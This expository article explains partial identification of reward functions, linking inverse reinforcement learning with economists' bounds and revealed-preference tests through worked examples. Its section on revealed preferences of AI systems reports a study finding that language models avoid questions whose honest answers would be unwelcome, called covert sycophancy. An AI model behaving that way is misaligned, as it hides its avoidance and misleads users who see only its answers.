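# Partial identification of reward functions from demonstrated choices

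## Choices, rewards and sets of possible explanations

Partial identification of reward functions is a method for inferring the goals of a person or machine from a record of its choices when more than one explanation fits the record. It keeps every explanation that fits and reports what they have in common, whereas most methods for inferring goals from choices produce a single best guess.

Economists have drawn conclusions about preferences from choices since the 1930s, and since about 1990 they have built a general theory of what can be inferred from incomplete data. Computer scientists began working on the problem around 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement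 Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they independently developed much the same mathematics. A *demonstration* is a recorded choice, or a recorded sequence of situations and choices, and the *demonstrator* is whoever made the choices.

### A kitchen as a decision process

Both fields describe behaviour with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making a series of choices. Suppose Mara cooks every evening. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here is whether the kitchen is tidy or messy when she comes home. Her *actions* are washing up after dinner and leaving the dishes. If she washes up, the kitchen will be tidy the next evening, and if she doesn't, it will be messy. (In general, the next state can depend on chance.) A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.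 Mara's policy is to wash up every evening, whether the kitchen was tidy or messy when she came home.

A *reward* is a number for each state and action, higher for what the demonstrator wants more. For example, Mara might get 3 points for an evening with a tidy kitchen, 0 for an evening with a messy one, and −1 for the effort of washing up. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the day after is worth 0.81. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward she can expect from then on under her policy. If she washes up every evening, starting from a tidy kitchen gives her 2 points each evening, for a value of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Starting from a messy kitchen, she loses a point tonight and has a tidy kitchen from tomorrow, for a value of −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17.

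The *Q-value* of an action is the total she gets by taking that action once and going back to her policy afterwards. If she leaves the dishes tonight in a tidy kitchen, she gets 3 points now and a messy kitchen tomorrow, which is worth 17, so the Q-value is 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Here it is 18.3 − 20 = −1.7, so leaving the dishes once loses her 1.7 points. If no action in any state has a positive advantage, no other policy does better, and the policy is *optimal*.

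| State | Action | Reward | Q-value | Advantage | Discounted visits, starting messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Wash up | 2 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Tidy | Leave dishes | 3 | 18.3 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Messy | Wash up | −1 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Messy | Leave dishes | 0 | 15.3 | −1.7 | 0 |

The last column is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. If the kitchen is messy on the first evening, Mara washes up in a messy kitchen once and in a tidy one every evening after, for a discounted count of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Multiplying each reward by its count and adding the results recovers the policy's value, −1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 17. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to separate what a policy does from the value a given reward function assigns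 to it.

A *constraint* is a rule that excludes certain states, actions or policies regardless of the reward they bring. For example, Mara's lease might forbid leaving dirty dishes overnight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which allow no breaches, from soft constraints, which limit breaches only on average and so tolerate an occasional one. It gives the example of keeping a safe gap between cars when merging on a motorway. Drivers can follow this rule easily, but it is awkward to write down because the safe gap is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger in bad weather.

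### From choices back to aims

If we know Mara's rewards, we can calculate her best policy. The inverse problem is to infer which rewards she might be pursuing from her policy or a sample of demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) first formally stated the machine-learning version of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found what they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

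Many different rewards can explain why Mara washes up. Let *c* be the comfort of a tidy kitchen and *e* the effort of washing up. Leaving the dishes saves *e* tonight and loses *c* tomorrow, which is discounted to 0.9*c*, so washing up is optimal whenever *e* ≤ 0.9*c*. The pairs *c* = 3, *e* = 1 and *c* = 30, *e* = 10 both satisfy this. So do *c* = 0, *e* = −1, where Mara is indifferent to tidiness and enjoys scrubbing, and *c* = *e* = 0, where she cares about neither. If her lease might require her to wash up, every pair fits, including those where she loathes it and does it only because she has to. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

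The *feasible set* contains every explanation that fits. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) describe it as "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing". For problems with more states and actions, the set's formula is a longer list of inequalities like the one above.

Inferring rewards from choices requires an assumption about how wants turn into choices, which Skalse and Abate call the *behavioural model*. The inequality for the kitchen assumes exact optimisation, the strictest model, in which Mara always takes an action with the highest total. Suppose she leaves the dishes one evening in twenty. Under exact optimisation, she must then be indifferent, with *e* exactly equal to 0.9*c*. Under noisy optimisation, where better actions are more likely but not certain, she prefers washing up and sometimes slips. Economists often assume instead that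 the observer sees only part of the state, as Rawat and Rust explain. Perhaps a friend was visiting on those evenings, and leaving the dishes was the right thing to do. The same record gives a different feasible set under each assumption. Nobody expects any of these models to be exactly right, since a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would, in Skalse and Abate's view, answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

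Engineers care about the inverse problem because for many tasks they cannot write the reward down. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has such a formula for cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust present inverse reinforcement learning as a way to infer the reward from the behaviour of people who can already do the task. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

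Language models learn human preferences in a related way. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes such models as the interface through which preferences enter the system, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that many different rewards can explain the same comparisons. The choice among these rewards starts to matter when circumstances change. For example, if Mara buys a dishwasher, a household robot trained on *c* = 3, *e* = 1 would load it, while one trained on *c* = 0, *e* = −1 would keep scrubbing by hand.

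### Manski's bound

Economists worked out the logic of partial identification on a simpler problem, missing data. A pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question. Eighty answer, and 60 of those 80 say yes. What share of all 100 would say yes?

If all 20 silent people would say no, the share is 60%. If all of them would say yes, it is 80%. In symbols, with *u* for the unknown share of yes among the silent,

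share of yes = 0.75 × 0.80 + *u* × 0.20 = 0.60 + 0.20*u*,

and since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 60% and 80%. The width of the interval is exactly the share of missing answers.

The economist Charles Manski published this worst-case bound in 1989. His example, which Molinari retells in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), was the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later, when interviewers can find only some of the people they first met. People who are still homeless may well be harder to find, so we can't safely assume that the missing people resemble those who were found.

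A quantity is *point identified* if the data and the assumptions leave one possible value for it. It is *partially identified* if they leave several but rule some out. Before Manski's work, most researchers treated identification as all or nothing. Molinari considers the move away from that view the main lesson of Manski's example.

The interval from 60% to 80% is also a *sharp bound*, meaning that nobody can tighten it without new data or new assumptions, because the silent people could have answered in a way that produces any whole number of yeses from 60 to 80. "Between 50% and 90%" is also true but less informative. Molinari calls a looser set like this an outer region, and she warns that combining bounds that are each sharp alone can accidentally produce one. In the kitchen example, if *c* and *e* are limited to values between 0 and 1, *c* alone can be anything from 0 to 1 and *e* alone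 anything from 0 to 0.9, and both bounds are sharp. But these separate ranges don't record which combinations of *c* and *e* are feasible, so they allow *c* = 0.1 with *e* = 0.8, which cannot explain why Mara washes up.

Stronger assumptions can give narrower answers. If the 20 silent people are just like the 80 who answered, the share is exactly 75%. But Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, stated in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. Some assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. Suppose the records of three clinicians, each with missing outcomes, put patients' survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is assumed to be the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, so between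 0.5 and 0.6. The third interval sets the lower bound and the second sets the upper, so the first has no effect, although it is the narrowest. Feasible sets of rewards can be combined in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) intersects one set for each of several imperfect demonstrators.

Manski soon applied the bound to medical treatments, where a patient's outcome under the treatment she did not receive is always missing. Demonstrations closely resemble this case, because a record of choices does not show what would have followed from the actions the demonstrator did not take. The study of choice also has an older line of work on bounds, from Paul Samuelson in 1938 through Afriat's theorem of 1967, which tests whether a list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a fixed preference.

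Many researchers dislike answers of this kind. The statistician William Cochran, who had suggested something similar for surveys with two colleagues in 1954, later played the idea down because the worst-case bounds were too wide to be useful. His complaint is partly fair, since a bound from 10% to 90% settles few questions. Researchers usually pick one hypothesis that fits instead, often the simplest. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and of no demonstration that picking one leads to better decisions.

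To choose one reward from the many that could explain an observed policy, Ng and Russell suggested taking the one that best separates that policy from the alternatives. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that it is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one.

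### Sampling error and ambiguity

So far the question concerned only the 100 people polled. If they are a random sample from a city, the result is also uncertain because another 100 would have answered a little differently. This is *sampling error*, and more of the same data removes it. The uncertainty about the silent people is *ambiguity*. If the pollster asks 10,000 people and a fifth of them again stay silent, the gap between the lowest and highest possible results is still 20 points. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two in 1949 with a thought experiment in which the distribution of the observations is known perfectly, as if from infinitely many of them. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can reduce the ambiguity that remains.

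Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show how to report both at once by extending the bound a little at each end to allow for sampling error. Their intervals can be slightly shorter than an interval meant to cover the whole bound, because the true share cannot be near both ends. For the poll of 100, a 95% interval for the city's share runs from roughly 52% to 87%. With 10,000 people it runs from about 59% to 81%, and no sample size will narrow it beyond 60% to 80%.

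The same is true of demonstrations. Watching Mara for a year instead of a week shows much more exactly how often she washes up, but it doesn't rule out any of the pairs with *e* ≤ 0.9*c*. Lazzati and colleagues state the general result that infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, however many there are.

### When a claim counts as certified

A claim is *certified* only if it holds in every member of the feasible set. In the earlier poll of 100 people, "Most of them would say yes" is certified because the lowest possible count is 60. "At least 70 would say yes" is true in some members and false in others, so it is unresolved, however plausible it sounds. "More than 90 would say yes" is false in every member, so its denial is certified.

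If Mara has no lease to worry about, the rule certifies that washing up bothers her at most nine tenths as much as a tidy kitchen pleases her, but not that she likes a tidy kitchen, because the set still includes the explanation that she simply enjoys scrubbing.

Prohibitions work the same way. An action is *certified forbidden* if every member of the feasible set prohibits it, *certified safe* if every member permits it, and *unresolved* otherwise. If the observer has not read Mara's lease, leaving the dishes overnight is unresolved, because some explanations of her behaviour include a clause against it and others do not.

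If Mara does not choose as the behavioural model assumes, her true reward may lie outside the feasible set, and a claim that holds in every member can then be false of her. Stronger assumptions shrink the set and so certify more claims, but by Manski's law they also make the conclusions less credible. If the assumptions contradict the data, no explanation fits and the set is empty. Every claim then holds trivially in every member, so the rule would certify any claim. An empty feasible set is therefore evidence against the behavioural model, and an analyst has to check for it before certifying a claim.

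## Bounds on preferences from purchases and menus

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists study what people buy rather than the satisfaction they get from it. He wanted to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). Utility is the economists' counterpart of reward. Samuelson reasoned that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the first at least as much. Economists call this *revealed preference*.

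Samuelson assumed that the economist knows what a person would buy at every possible price. Real records are short lists of purchases. The mathematician and economist Sydney Afriat worked out what such a list implies about the buyer's preferences. His theorem appeared in the discussion paper *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), which was published in a journal in 1967.

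### Two shopping trips

Suppose Mara buys apples and cherries. In July both cost €1 a kilo, and she buys 5 kilos of each for €10. In September apples still cost €1 but cherries cost €3, and she buys 7.5 kilos of apples and 1.5 of cherries for €12. Her baskets, with apples listed first, are (5, 5) and (7.5, 1.5).

A basket she bought is *directly revealed preferred* to any basket that would have cost no more at the time. In July she spent €10 on (5, 5) when (7.5, 1.5) would have cost €9, so (5, 5) is directly revealed preferred to (7.5, 1.5). If she always prefers more fruit, the preference is strict, because she could have bought (7.5, 1.5) and spent the remaining euro on more apples. Her September purchase of (7.5, 1.5) doesn't reveal the opposite preference, because she spent only €12 and (5, 5) would then have cost €20.

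The basket (11, 0), eleven kilos of apples and no cherries, would have cost €11 in July, more than she spent, so the July purchase alone doesn't show whether she prefers (5, 5) to it. But (11, 0) would have cost €11 in September too, when she spent €12 on (7.5, 1.5), so she prefers (7.5, 1.5) to (11, 0). She also prefers (5, 5) to (7.5, 1.5), so if her preferences are transitive, she prefers (5, 5) to (11, 0). A basket is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another when a chain of direct comparisons like this one leads from the first to the second.

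The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if one of these chains shows basket A is at least as good as basket B, Mara never buys B when A would have cost less. The only chain between her two purchases runs from (5, 5) to (7.5, 1.5), and (5, 5) cost €8 more when she bought (7.5, 1.5), so GARP holds.

### Afriat's inequalities

Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. The function has to respond to having more, because a person who is indifferent to everything could buy anything. (The same assumption would rule out the version of Mara who cares about neither tidiness nor effort.)

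The theorem also gives a recipe for finding the utility functions. For each purchase *t*, with prices *p*ₜ and basket *x*ₜ, look for a utility level *U*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

*U*ₛ − *U*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (cost of *x*ₛ at prices *p*ₜ − cost of *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain where the inequality comes from. Suppose utility is concave, so that its graph never rises above a tangent and each extra kilo of a fruit adds no more utility than the one before. Then the gain from switching baskets is at most the change in each fruit's quantity times its slope at the old basket, summed over the fruits. If Mara has spent her money as well as possible, the slope for each fruit is its price times a common factor *λ*ₜ, the utility of one more euro, since otherwise she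 would move a euro from one fruit to the other. Replacing each slope with *λ*ₜ times the price gives the inequality.

For Mara's purchases, with July as 1 and September as 2, there are two inequalities:

*U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ *λ*₁ × (9 − 10) and *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ *λ*₂ × (20 − 12),

which together give *λ*₁ ≤ *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ 8*λ*₂.

The unknowns are the two utilities and the two multipliers. The prices and quantities are known, so the inequalities are linear in the unknowns even though the utility function is curved. Linear programming can solve thousands of such inequalities. For *N* purchases, Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives *N*² constraints on 2*N* unknowns. Each *λ* must be above zero, and linear programs can't handle strict inequalities. But multiplying every unknown by the same positive number preserves the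 inequalities, so it is enough to require each *λ* to be at least 1.

Other questions about preferences are harder to test. For example, testing whether people rank baskets of food the same way regardless of what else they own requires inequalities that contain the ratio of two unknown multipliers. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that checking these inequalities becomes intractable for very large datasets.

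If both of Mara's multipliers are 1, the utility difference between her baskets can be any value from 1 to 8. Utility has no natural unit, so the analyst can set one multiplier to 1 without assuming anything, but setting both to 1 requires assuming that an extra euro was worth as much to Mara in July as in September. Without that assumption, the two purchases show only that she prefers (5, 5), and the utility difference could be any positive number. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best-fitting utility function is of no use here, because any increasing transformation of it would explain the purchases equally well.

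### Better, worse and unranked

In 1982 the economist Hal Varian showed how to use GARP to compare baskets that the buyer never bought. A basket is certified worse than (5, 5) if a chain of purchases reveals that (5, 5) is preferred to it, as with (11, 0). A basket is certified better if buying it would reveal it preferred to (5, 5) at all prices where Mara could buy it without violating GARP. Baskets that meet neither condition are unranked.

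| Basket | Cost in July (she spent €10) | Cost in September (she spent €12) | Compared with (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7.5, 1.5) | €9 | €12 | Worse, directly |
| (11, 0) | €11 | €11 | Worse, through (7.5, 1.5) |
| (4, 8) | €12 | €28 | Unranked |
| (13, 0) | €13 | €13 | Unranked |
| (6, 6) | €12 | €24 | Better, more of both |

Mara could not have afforded (4, 8) on either trip, and it has fewer apples than (5, 5), so her purchases don't show which of the two she prefers. A third purchase could reveal either preference. If both fruits cost €1 again and she spent €12 on (4, 8), she would show that she prefers it to (5, 5). If apples cost €4 and cherries €1 and she spent €25 on (5, 5), she would show that she prefers (5, 5), because (4, 8) would have cost €24. Either purchase would be consistent with the two she has already made.

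Afriat's theorem also supplies a formula for a utility function that explains the data. A basket's utility is the smallest value, across all purchases *t*, of *U*ₜ plus *λ*ₜ times what the basket would have cost then minus what she spent. With *U*₁ = 4, *U*₂ = 0 and both multipliers at 1, (11, 0) gets the smaller of 5 and −1, which is −1, correctly below both of her purchases. But (4, 8) gets the smaller of 6 and 16, which puts it above (5, 5). The formula gives (4, 8) a higher utility than (5, 5) for every solution of the inequalities, because (4, 8) would have cost more in both months. Adding a term for the imagined €25 purchase, with the same utility of 4 and a multiplier of 1, gives another function that explains both real trips but puts (4, 8) at 3, below (5, 5). So an analyst who checked only the functions that the formula produces, even for every solution of the inequalities, would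 wrongly conclude that Mara certainly prefers (4, 8).

Varian's method also depends on an assumption that can't be tested with purchase data. Consider the basket halfway between Mara's two purchases, (6.25, 3.25). At any prices, it costs the average of the other two, so at least one of them costs no more than it does. Buying the halfway basket would therefore show that Mara likes it at least as much as the September basket, (7.5, 1.5), or at least as much as (5, 5), which she prefers to the September basket. Either way, the method ranks the halfway basket above the September one. But this argument assumes that she would buy the halfway basket at some prices, and a person who dislikes mixtures never would. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that with ordinary budgets no finite list of purchases can show whether utility is concave. The assumption doesn't affect whether Mara passes the test,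 but it does affect what the analyst may conclude about baskets she hasn't bought.

Further assumptions shrink the unranked region. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015), in *Homothetic Efficiency and Test Power*, add *homotheticity*, under which a person who prefers one basket to another also prefers twice the first to twice the second. This assumption ranks (13, 0) below (5, 5). In July €10 would have bought the September basket enlarged by a ninth, about 8.3 kilos of apples and 1.7 of cherries, so Mara likes (5, 5) at least as much as that. Under homotheticity, she would also have bought the enlarged basket in September with €13.33. She could have afforded (13, 0) with that money, so she prefers the enlarged basket to it. (5, 5) and (4, 8) remain unranked. Heufer and Hjertstrand caution that real data rarely pass the test for homotheticity, and they offer a way to measure how far the data depart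 from it.

### Demand at new prices

The same reasoning bounds what Mara will buy next. Suppose that in October apples cost €1 and cherries €2, and that she has €15, exactly enough for (5, 5). Buying 3 kilos of apples and 6 of cherries in October would violate GARP, because that basket would have cost €9 in July, when she chose (5, 5) instead. The same goes for any October basket with more than 5 kilos of cherries, so 5 kilos is an upper bound on the cherries she will buy. Her two purchases give no lower bound above zero.

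Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, tighten such bounds by estimating how purchases at each observed set of prices change with total spending (the Engel curve) and applying revealed preference to these curves rather than to single baskets. Suppose we knew that at September prices Mara always buys five times as many apples as cherries, however much she spends. At October prices, €15 would just buy a basket in that ratio, with about 10.7 kilos of apples and 2.1 of cherries. Any €15 October basket with fewer cherries would have cost less than this one at September prices, so choosing it would again violate GARP. Her October demand for cherries must therefore lie between 2.1 and 5 kilos.

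Blundell and colleagues call their bounds "best" because they are sharp. The bounds can differ between richer and poorer households, and they don't require choosing a formula for utility or demand. However, estimating the curves adds sampling error, and the estimated curves can violate revealed preference even if the households don't. Blundell and colleagues measure how much preferences would have to shift to explain such violations.

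### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose that in September Mara had instead bought 2 kilos of apples and 7 of cherries for €23. This basket would have cost €9 in July, so in July she preferred (5, 5) to it. But (5, 5) would have cost €20 in September, so in September she preferred (2, 7). These choices violate GARP, so no utility function that increases with quantity explains both purchases, and the feasible set is empty.

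Discarding the model over one euro seems excessive, and Varian argued that nearly optimal behaviour is as good as optimal for most purposes. The most popular measure of how close behaviour is to optimal is *Afriat's efficiency index*. A basket counts as rejected only if it would have cost less than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For these purchases the index is 0.9. If only baskets under €9 count as rejected in July, (2, 7) is no longer among them. Economists interpret this as Mara wasting up to a tenth of her money. The allowance also weakens the bounds, since her July purchase no longer ranks (5, 5) above a basket that would have cost €9.50.

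Another measure of inconsistency is the smallest number of purchases we must drop to make the rest consistent (here, one of the two). The *money pump index* is the share of Mara's spending that a trader could gain by exploiting the contradiction. In July the trader buys (2, 7) for €9 and swaps it for her (5, 5), worth €10. She accepts because her September purchase shows that she prefers (2, 7). In September the trader buys (5, 5) for €20 and swaps it for her (2, 7), worth €23. She accepts because her July purchase shows the opposite preference. The trader makes €1 and then €3, a total of €4, or 12% of the €33 she spent.

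If a buyer's preferences form a cycle over three or more baskets, but no two purchases contradict each other directly, the purchases violate GARP but satisfy Samuelson's original, weaker axiom. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that we may then learn little about the buyer's preferences from Varian's method, and they derive new bounds for such buyers. Without transitivity, for example, we could no longer infer from Mara's two original purchases that she ranks (5, 5) above (11, 0).

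Passing GARP can also be poor evidence that a buyer maximises anything. In the original example, Mara would violate GARP only if her July basket had at most 1 kilo of cherries and her September basket had at least 1 kilo. If she had spent the same amounts but picked her baskets at random, the first would happen 10% of the time and the second 75%, so she would fail 7.5% of the time and pass the other 92.5%. Demuynck and Hjertstrand call this probability of failing the *power* of the test and recommend weighing it against the share of people who pass. Power is higher when budgets cross in ways that give an inconsistent buyer more chances to violate GARP.

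### Options the buyer never noticed

The comparisons so far assume that Mara considered all the baskets she could afford. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has stable preferences but applies them only to the options she notices. A single choice then reveals nothing about what she prefers, because the chosen option may be the only one she noticed.

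Their model requires attention to follow one rule, which Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) state in terms of choices: removing an option that the person did not notice must not change what she chooses. This is enough to recover some preferences. Suppose a shop sells apricot, blackberry and cherry jam, and Mara takes apricot. The next week blackberry has sold out, and she takes cherry. Since her choice changed when blackberry was removed, she must have noticed it in the first week. She took apricot anyway, so she prefers apricot to blackberry. Her choices don't settle how she ranks apricot and cherry. On the standard view they are contradictory, because she preferred apricot to cherry one week and cherry to apricot the next. Under this model, she may prefer cherry and have overlooked it in the first week, or prefer apricot and have overlooked it in the second.

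Masatlioglu and colleagues warn that judgments about what is good for people can mislead unless they specify how those people choose. A shop that dropped cherry jam because Mara passed it over in the first week might be removing her favourite. Similarly, a demonstrator who never takes an action may never have thought of it.

Testing such theories is harder than testing GARP. Theorists usually derive the tests by assuming that a person's choice from every possible menu is on record, but real records cover only a few menus. *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021) shows that earlier attempts to apply the tests to partial records could pass data that the theory cannot explain. Each recorded choice may look consistent with the theory even when there is no way to fill in the missing choices that is consistent with it.

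### Revealed preferences of AI systems

Afriat's test needs only prices and purchases, or data that play the same roles. Krishnamurthy applies it to an adversary's radar that adapts its signals to what it tracks. A drone's manoeuvres serve as the prices and the radar's responses as the purchases. If these data satisfy GARP, the responses are consistent with maximising some utility under a budget. The observer can then recover a set of such utilities and predict how the radar will respond to new manoeuvres.

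Language models seldom face budgets of this kind, so researchers usually offer them pairs of options. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked about hypothetical choices. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models were more likely to pick the shorter one if the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

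The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a user who sees only a model's answers would not notice which questions it prefers to avoid.

The study measured consistency by counting how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models produced fewer such cycles. This resembles checking GARP, but with pairs of tasks instead of budgets. The scores come from a model of noisy choice that gives each option a single number rather than a range. The explanations for the preferences are less reliable than the data on choices, because the 20 models also labelled which questions had uncomfortable answers or carried a risk of harm, and their labels agreed only moderately.

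Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study an AI assistant that recommends one option from each menu but may misread the menu by overlooking options or adding ones that are not on it. They assume only that if one menu contains another, the assistant's reading of the larger menu contains its reading of the smaller. If the assistant recommends *y* from the smaller menu and *x* from the larger, then both readings include *y*, so it prefers *x* to *y*. They prove that an assistant's recommendations fit this model exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle.

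Suppose the assistant, rather than Mara, had picked the jam. It recommended apricot from all three and cherry when the options were apricot and cherry. Under this model, these choices imply that it prefers apricot to cherry, but they don't determine how it ranks apricot and blackberry. Under the attention model, they implied a preference for apricot over blackberry but didn't determine the ranking of apricot and cherry. The standard model could not explain the choices.

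Even a complete record of recommendations may leave much of the assistant's ranking undetermined. Kops and Tsakas give an example with three options in which we can infer from the record that the assistant ranks *x* above *y*, but *z* could come first, second or last. They conclude that an assistant could always recommend what the user would have chosen and still not share the user's preferences.

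A stronger assumption removes the ambiguity, namely that the assistant's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only when the first menu actually contains the second. The record then identifies both its preferences and its misreadings. Offering it one option at a time shows what it takes each option to be. The assistant can still give bad advice, for instance if it consistently mistakes *x* for *y*, *y* for *z* and *z* for *x*, and so recommends *y* when only *x* is available. Ruling this out also requires its recommendations to satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom, which here means that if it ever picks *x* when *y* is available, it never picks *y* when *x* is available. These results require a recommendation from every possible menu, and ten options make 1,023 menus.

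## The rewards that make an observed policy optimal

A purchase reveals a preference only over baskets the buyer could have afforded that day. In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which state comes next, so choosing it reveals something about later rewards. As in Afriat's theorem, a list of linear inequalities captures everything the choices imply.

The simplest version of the problem assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that the analyst knows how each action affects the next state and what the demonstrator would do in every state. There is no sampling error under these assumptions, so any uncertainty about the reward exists because different rewards can make the same policy optimal.

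### Two offices

Suppose Mara rents a desk by the month in one of two offices. The state is the office she is in, and each month she chooses whether to *stay* there or *switch* to the other for the next month. Switching carries no penalty. A month in office 1 gives her a reward of *r*₁ and a month in office 2 gives her *r*₂, both between −1 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9. Mara always switches out of office 1 and always stays in office 2.

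If she starts in office 2, she remains there, for a value of *r*₂ + 0.9*r*₂ + 0.81*r*₂ + … = 10*r*₂. If she starts in office 1, she spends one month there and then moves for good, for a value of *r*₁ + 0.9 × 10*r*₂ = *r*₁ + 9*r*₂. This month's reward is the same whether she stays or switches, so her policy is optimal if being in office 2 next month is worth at least as much as being in office 1:

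10*r*₂ ≥ *r*₁ + 9*r*₂, or *r*₂ ≥ *r*₁.

Her choice in office 2 gives the same inequality, because it is also a choice between the two offices for next month. Since both rewards lie between −1 and 1, *r*₂ − *r*₁ is between 0 and 2. These bounds are sharp, because the difference is 0 if she likes the offices equally and 2 if *r*₁ = −1 and *r*₂ = 1.

Mara's behaviour determines only the lower end of the bound, and the upper end comes entirely from the scale the analyst chose. Her policy also doesn't show whether she likes either office, since she might hate both and find office 2 slightly less bad.

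Mara's policy would have revealed more if she had always stayed where she was. Staying in office 1 would have shown that *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂, and staying in office 2 would have shown that *r*₂ ≥ *r*₁, so the two rewards would have to be equal.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived these inequalities for any finite number of states. Let *R* be the list of rewards, one per state. Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, and *P*ₐ the same table if she took action *a* everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the list of values *V* satisfies *V* = *R* + *γPV*, where *γ* is the discount factor. Solving for *V* gives

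*V* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse equals *I* + *γP* + *γ*²*P*² + …, which counts the discounted visits to each state from each starting point. For Mara its rows are (1, 9) and (0, 10), the coefficients in the two values above.

The policy is optimal if no action leads to a better next state on average than the demonstrator's own, so that *PV* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* for every action *a*. Substituting for *V* gives Ng and Russell's condition:

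(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n*(*k* − 1) inequalities in *n* unknown rewards. They are linear because the policy is already known. Checking whether a given policy is best for a reward takes only arithmetic, without the search needed to find the best policy. When there are too many states to list, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a room's light and noise, which makes the inequalities linear in the weights.

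Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point. A reward can make the policy the only optimal one exactly when all of these points lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin. Mara's two inequalities both give the point (−1, 1), so such a surface exists. If she always stayed put, the points would be (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which lie in opposite directions from the origin, so no reward could make that policy the only optimal one.

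Small mistakes about the environment can reverse an inequality. Suppose Mara takes the early train, which gets her a window desk 51% of the time, instead of the later train, which would get her one 50% of the time. If she cares only about desks, she likes window desks at least as much as the others. An analyst who put the early train's figure at 49% would conclude the opposite. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example like this and show that it requires the reward to depend only on the state. If the reward can also vary with the action and the time step, a small error about the environment causes only a small change in the feasible set.

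### Bounding a quantity with a linear program

An analyst usually wants to know something specific, such as how much worse one policy is than another. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so the difference between two policies' values is also a weighted sum of rewards. Two linear programs, one minimizing and one maximizing, give sharp lower and upper bounds on any such sum over the feasible set.

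Mara's feasible set is a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), listing *r*₁ first. A weighted sum reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, so we can find the bounds by checking these three points.

| Quantity | Formula | Before seeing her policy | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in office 1 | *r*₁ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Reward in office 2 | *r*₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
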